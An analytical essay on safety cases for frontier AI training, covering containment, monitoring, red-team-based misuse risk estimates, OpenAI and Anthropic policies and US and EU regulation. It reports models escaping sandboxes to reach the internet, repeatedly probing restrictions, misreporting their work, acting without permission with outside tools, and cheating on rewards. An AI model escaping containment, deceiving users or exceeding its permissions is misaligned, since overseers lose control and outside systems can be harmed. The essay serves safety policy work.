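The first term is the expected number of unstopped escapes, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unstopped escape. Here the term is 2 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Adding 0.0005 for u gives 0.001, which just meets the limit.

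The weakest claim is the one about joint failure. By the 3/n rule, 600 attempts without a success support the containment claim, and 60 stopped escapes support the monitoring claim. Under the same rule, supporting the joint claim would take about 6,000 comparable training runs without a joint failure, and no developer has nearly that many. Developers have to argue from the design instead, and such an argument can easily omit something, such as the possibility that several safeguards are inactive at once, as they were in OpenAI's July hacking test.

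A developer can obtain better evidence for the other claims. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team never built its own shutdown procedure. Detecting the problem and deciding to stop are now the slow steps. Detection took up to 15 minutes in the September escape.

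### From red-team effort to residual risk

Misuse calls for a different argument because how often people attempt it depends partly on how hard the safeguards make it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their example, a red team attacks a hypothetical developer's system to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort discourages misuse and how much risk remains.

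A simplified version shows how effort becomes risk. Let N be the number of people who would try to cause a certain harm with the model each year, s the share who persist despite the effort, q the amount by which the model's help raises their chance of success, and H the harm from one success. Then:

residual risk = N × s × q × H

Suppose N is 200, q is one percentage point and H is 1,000 units. Without safeguards everyone persists, and the model adds 2,000 units of expected harm a year. If evading the safeguards takes 40 hours and 5% of people persist, the model adds 100 units. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works in ten minutes and 90% persist, the figure rises to 1,800.

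The developer can repeat the calculation whenever the estimated effort changes, so Clymer and colleagues present it as a continuous signal of risk during deployment. This is a considerable advantage over a safety case that nobody updates after release. If the developer has set a limit of 300 units, it knows it must fix the published jailbreak quickly or restrict access until it can.

The main difficulty is that red-teaming measures only the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Nobody keeps records of how many people would attempt a biological attack, or how many would give up after a week of failed prompts. If the guess for the number of attackers is too low by a factor of ten, so is the estimate of risk, however careful the red team was. The estimate is still useful for comparing two sets of safeguards, because the error affects both equally, but it is much less reliable for showing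 that the risk is below a fixed limit.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning runs

On September 28, 2026, eight days after one of its models got online during training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. Safety cases for training are also difficult because the model changes during the run that the case is supposed to cover.

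The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends repairing tasks that reward cheating, hiding the chain of thought from graders, and limiting how often a model may recognize tests. To test containment, developers should use saved versions of the model from the run itself to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access. They should also keep unalterable records of agents' actions. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

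OpenAI's management rules are more unusual. As 卜淑情 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member writes a "dissent report" after looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for the case in their performance reviews. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the case.

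Requiring a dissent report is probably the most valuable of these rules, because people who have spent months preparing a run have little desire to find reasons against it. The report's author is also well placed to look for joint failures, which the separate containment and monitoring teams could each overlook. Having several vetoes adds less protection than one might expect, because everyone who holds one reads the same document and works for the same company.

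Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about any approach that depends on listing the risks in advance. He also wants an attempted violation to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it. The training-run example supports this, because a developer that ignores blocked attempts will underestimate k.

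OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes an earlier promise by OpenAI to publish, with each model launch, a report on how effective its safeguards are. The guidelines go further, because a report at launch comes too late to prevent harm during training.

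### When the evidence for one layer weakens

Suppose that, halfway through the training run, tests show the model making 20 attempts to leave its sandbox instead of two. The expected number of successful escapes rises from 0.0005 to 0.005, five times the limit for the whole case. The developer can strengthen another layer, narrow what the model does, or stop.

Compensating through monitoring alone would require staff to miss no more than 0.5% of escapes instead of 5%. Demonstrating that takes 600 successful trials instead of 60, and the monitor may not pass them. Even if it does, the developer has done nothing about events that defeat both layers, and the model now makes more attempts that could take advantage of such an event. Narrowing the run, for instance by removing all tasks that involve hacking, may reduce the number of attempts. If neither approach brings the estimate below the limit,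 the developer has to stop.

OpenAI combined these options when it paused its long-running model, improved it, and then restored it only for limited use, with more monitoring and more control for users.

One layer can replace another only if it works against the same harm. This may explain why OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead without permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

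OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening isolation and monitoring, but it did not accept these as substitutes for alignment in a public release. A sandbox cannot prevent an agent from lying about its work. A monitor may detect the lie, but many customers have no security team to receive the alert. Asking the user to approve each action would help prevent unauthorized steps, but it would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

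OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence of its priorities than it first appears. Sam Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Its predecessor was less than a month old, so skipping a version would do the company relatively little harm. Because commercial and safety reasons both favored the decision, the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a misaligned model that customers badly wanted. The company also hopes to continue training from the same base model, so it stopped only one release.

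With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on better alignment results to make up for lower monitorability. But some of those results came from reading the same chains of thought that had become less informative. A developer can't safely use one layer to make up for a decline in another when both rely on the same evidence.

### Whether containment can make up for weak alignment

People who favor relying on containment and monitoring point out that nobody can yet verify alignment, but developers can test containment by assuming the model is hostile. OpenAI takes this position for the research stage. Waiting for proof of alignment would also rule out training the models that researchers need to study the problem.

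Critics worry that this reasoning lets a developer keep training a model it knows is misaligned, as long as nothing has escaped. After each blocked attempt, a capable model is still free to try something else, and what it learns may carry over into deployment, where it is less contained. A sandbox that worked last year may not contain this year's model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself concluded that sandboxing alone was not enough for highly capable models.

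Commentators also disagree about what containment has to guarantee. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee that its models will not interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the company paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. His distinction seems right, although a developer may not know in advance which kind of damage it is risking.

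Much of this dispute depends on whether misalignment has been observed or is only possible. If a developer has no sign of misalignment but can't rule it out, containment and monitoring are the most defensible basis for going ahead, because they can be tested under the assumption that alignment has failed. Once the developer has seen the model repeatedly try to get around its restrictions, the developer should find the cause before training it further, because continuing would mean relying entirely on the remaining safeguards. In both cases, the argument for containment no longer holds once the model is more skilled than the attackers who tested the containment.

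### Delay, staff and rivals

Even effective safeguards are expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Monitoring also required computing power.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens of technical employees had already moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will extend the delay if progress by January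 is unsatisfactory.

In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The same report cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a one-week delay loses about as much progress as a two-week delay did before.

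A rival that skips the safeguards avoids these drawbacks and may overtake the careful developer, which can then argue that its restraint protects nobody. Anthropic partly adopted this argument when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

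This reasoning is partly right, because a pause by one company cannot prevent harm from another's model. But if every developer adopts the rule, nobody will pause in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The rule also does not account for harm that does not depend on rivals. Training a model that may break out of its developer's sandbox is no safer when a competitor is reckless.

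OpenAI's stated policy is stricter. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promises that the company will slow or stop developing or deploying a system if it cannot sufficiently safeguard it and going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. He adds that if certain safety standards require slower progress in capabilities, the standards should come first. However, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still allows it to adjust its requirements in response to a rival, and the company decides for itself what counts as sufficient.

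Both companies paused some work in 2026, so competition has not made restraint impossible. Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16% on the day it announced the delay, although one day's trading is poor evidence of what a pause costs in the long run.

### Proposals for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each proposed industry-wide limits. Amodei asked Congress to let authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His other proposed rules would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta's article *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* compares this wait to a control rod, which slows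 the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

InfoCom notes that Anthropic plans to test a waiting period of only 14 days. A short trial is a sensible way to learn the drawbacks of waiting, but it will provide limited evidence about a period four to six times as long. The wait helps only if developers use the time to test the new model and have the power to withhold it from research when the tests go badly.

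On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed their own thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would depend on monitorability. They argue that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind others. They give their own September pause as an example, saying that it put them at a real competitive disadvantage and that they did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay published eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

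The two proposals differ most in enforcement. Amodei wants a law, whereas Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, as InfoCom points out. OpenAI published its models' scores over time on perplexity, its preferred measure of capability, but the scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company could not credibly use such a measure to show that it had stayed below a limit or that a competitor had passed one.

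Neither proposal would directly bind developers in other countries. To address this, Amodei proposes in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, a block on China's remote access to data centers, and better protection of weights. If these measures preserved the American lead, US companies could move more slowly. The argument depends on the controls working, and the theft of one set of weights could suddenly eliminate the lead. Weight security therefore matters even to someone mainly concerned with alignment, because it helps give developers time for alignment work.

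Other critics think the proposals do not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He believes that people can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. A limit tied to safeguards can still amount to a ban if nobody can demonstrate the safeguards, so the practical difference between the two depends on who judges the evidence.

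Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could agree on how to measure monitorability sooner than Congress could pass a law. But its members would be setting their own standards, and Amodei argues that one company backing out of voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate safety and security commitments for the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks, apply suitable safety measures, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. For security, they also agree to state which attackers they intend to stop and to protect the model and its infrastructure against them. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

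California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The safety part covers how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their mitigations are adequate, and the security part covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The act sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promises less can comply more easily.

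OpenAI's governance framework, published in May 2026 to cover both regimes, shows how a developer can address its safety and security duties. For safety, the company will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. For security, it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires approval from more than one person. Meeting the security duties does not show that the safety duties are met, because a model with well-protected weights can still be dangerous.

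New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lehane lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures as safeguards that other states should converge on to create a baseline for Congress to adopt later.

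These rules fit released models better than training runs. OpenAI says the processes in its governance framework apply to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. But the July and September escapes both happened before release. Amodei's proposal would extend mandatory risk assessments to internal training. Lehane wants to require developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organization whose protected systems their models break into during development or evaluation.

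The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026. The debate over legislation will resume when the new Congress convenes in January. Under Amodei's plan, federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed every rule.
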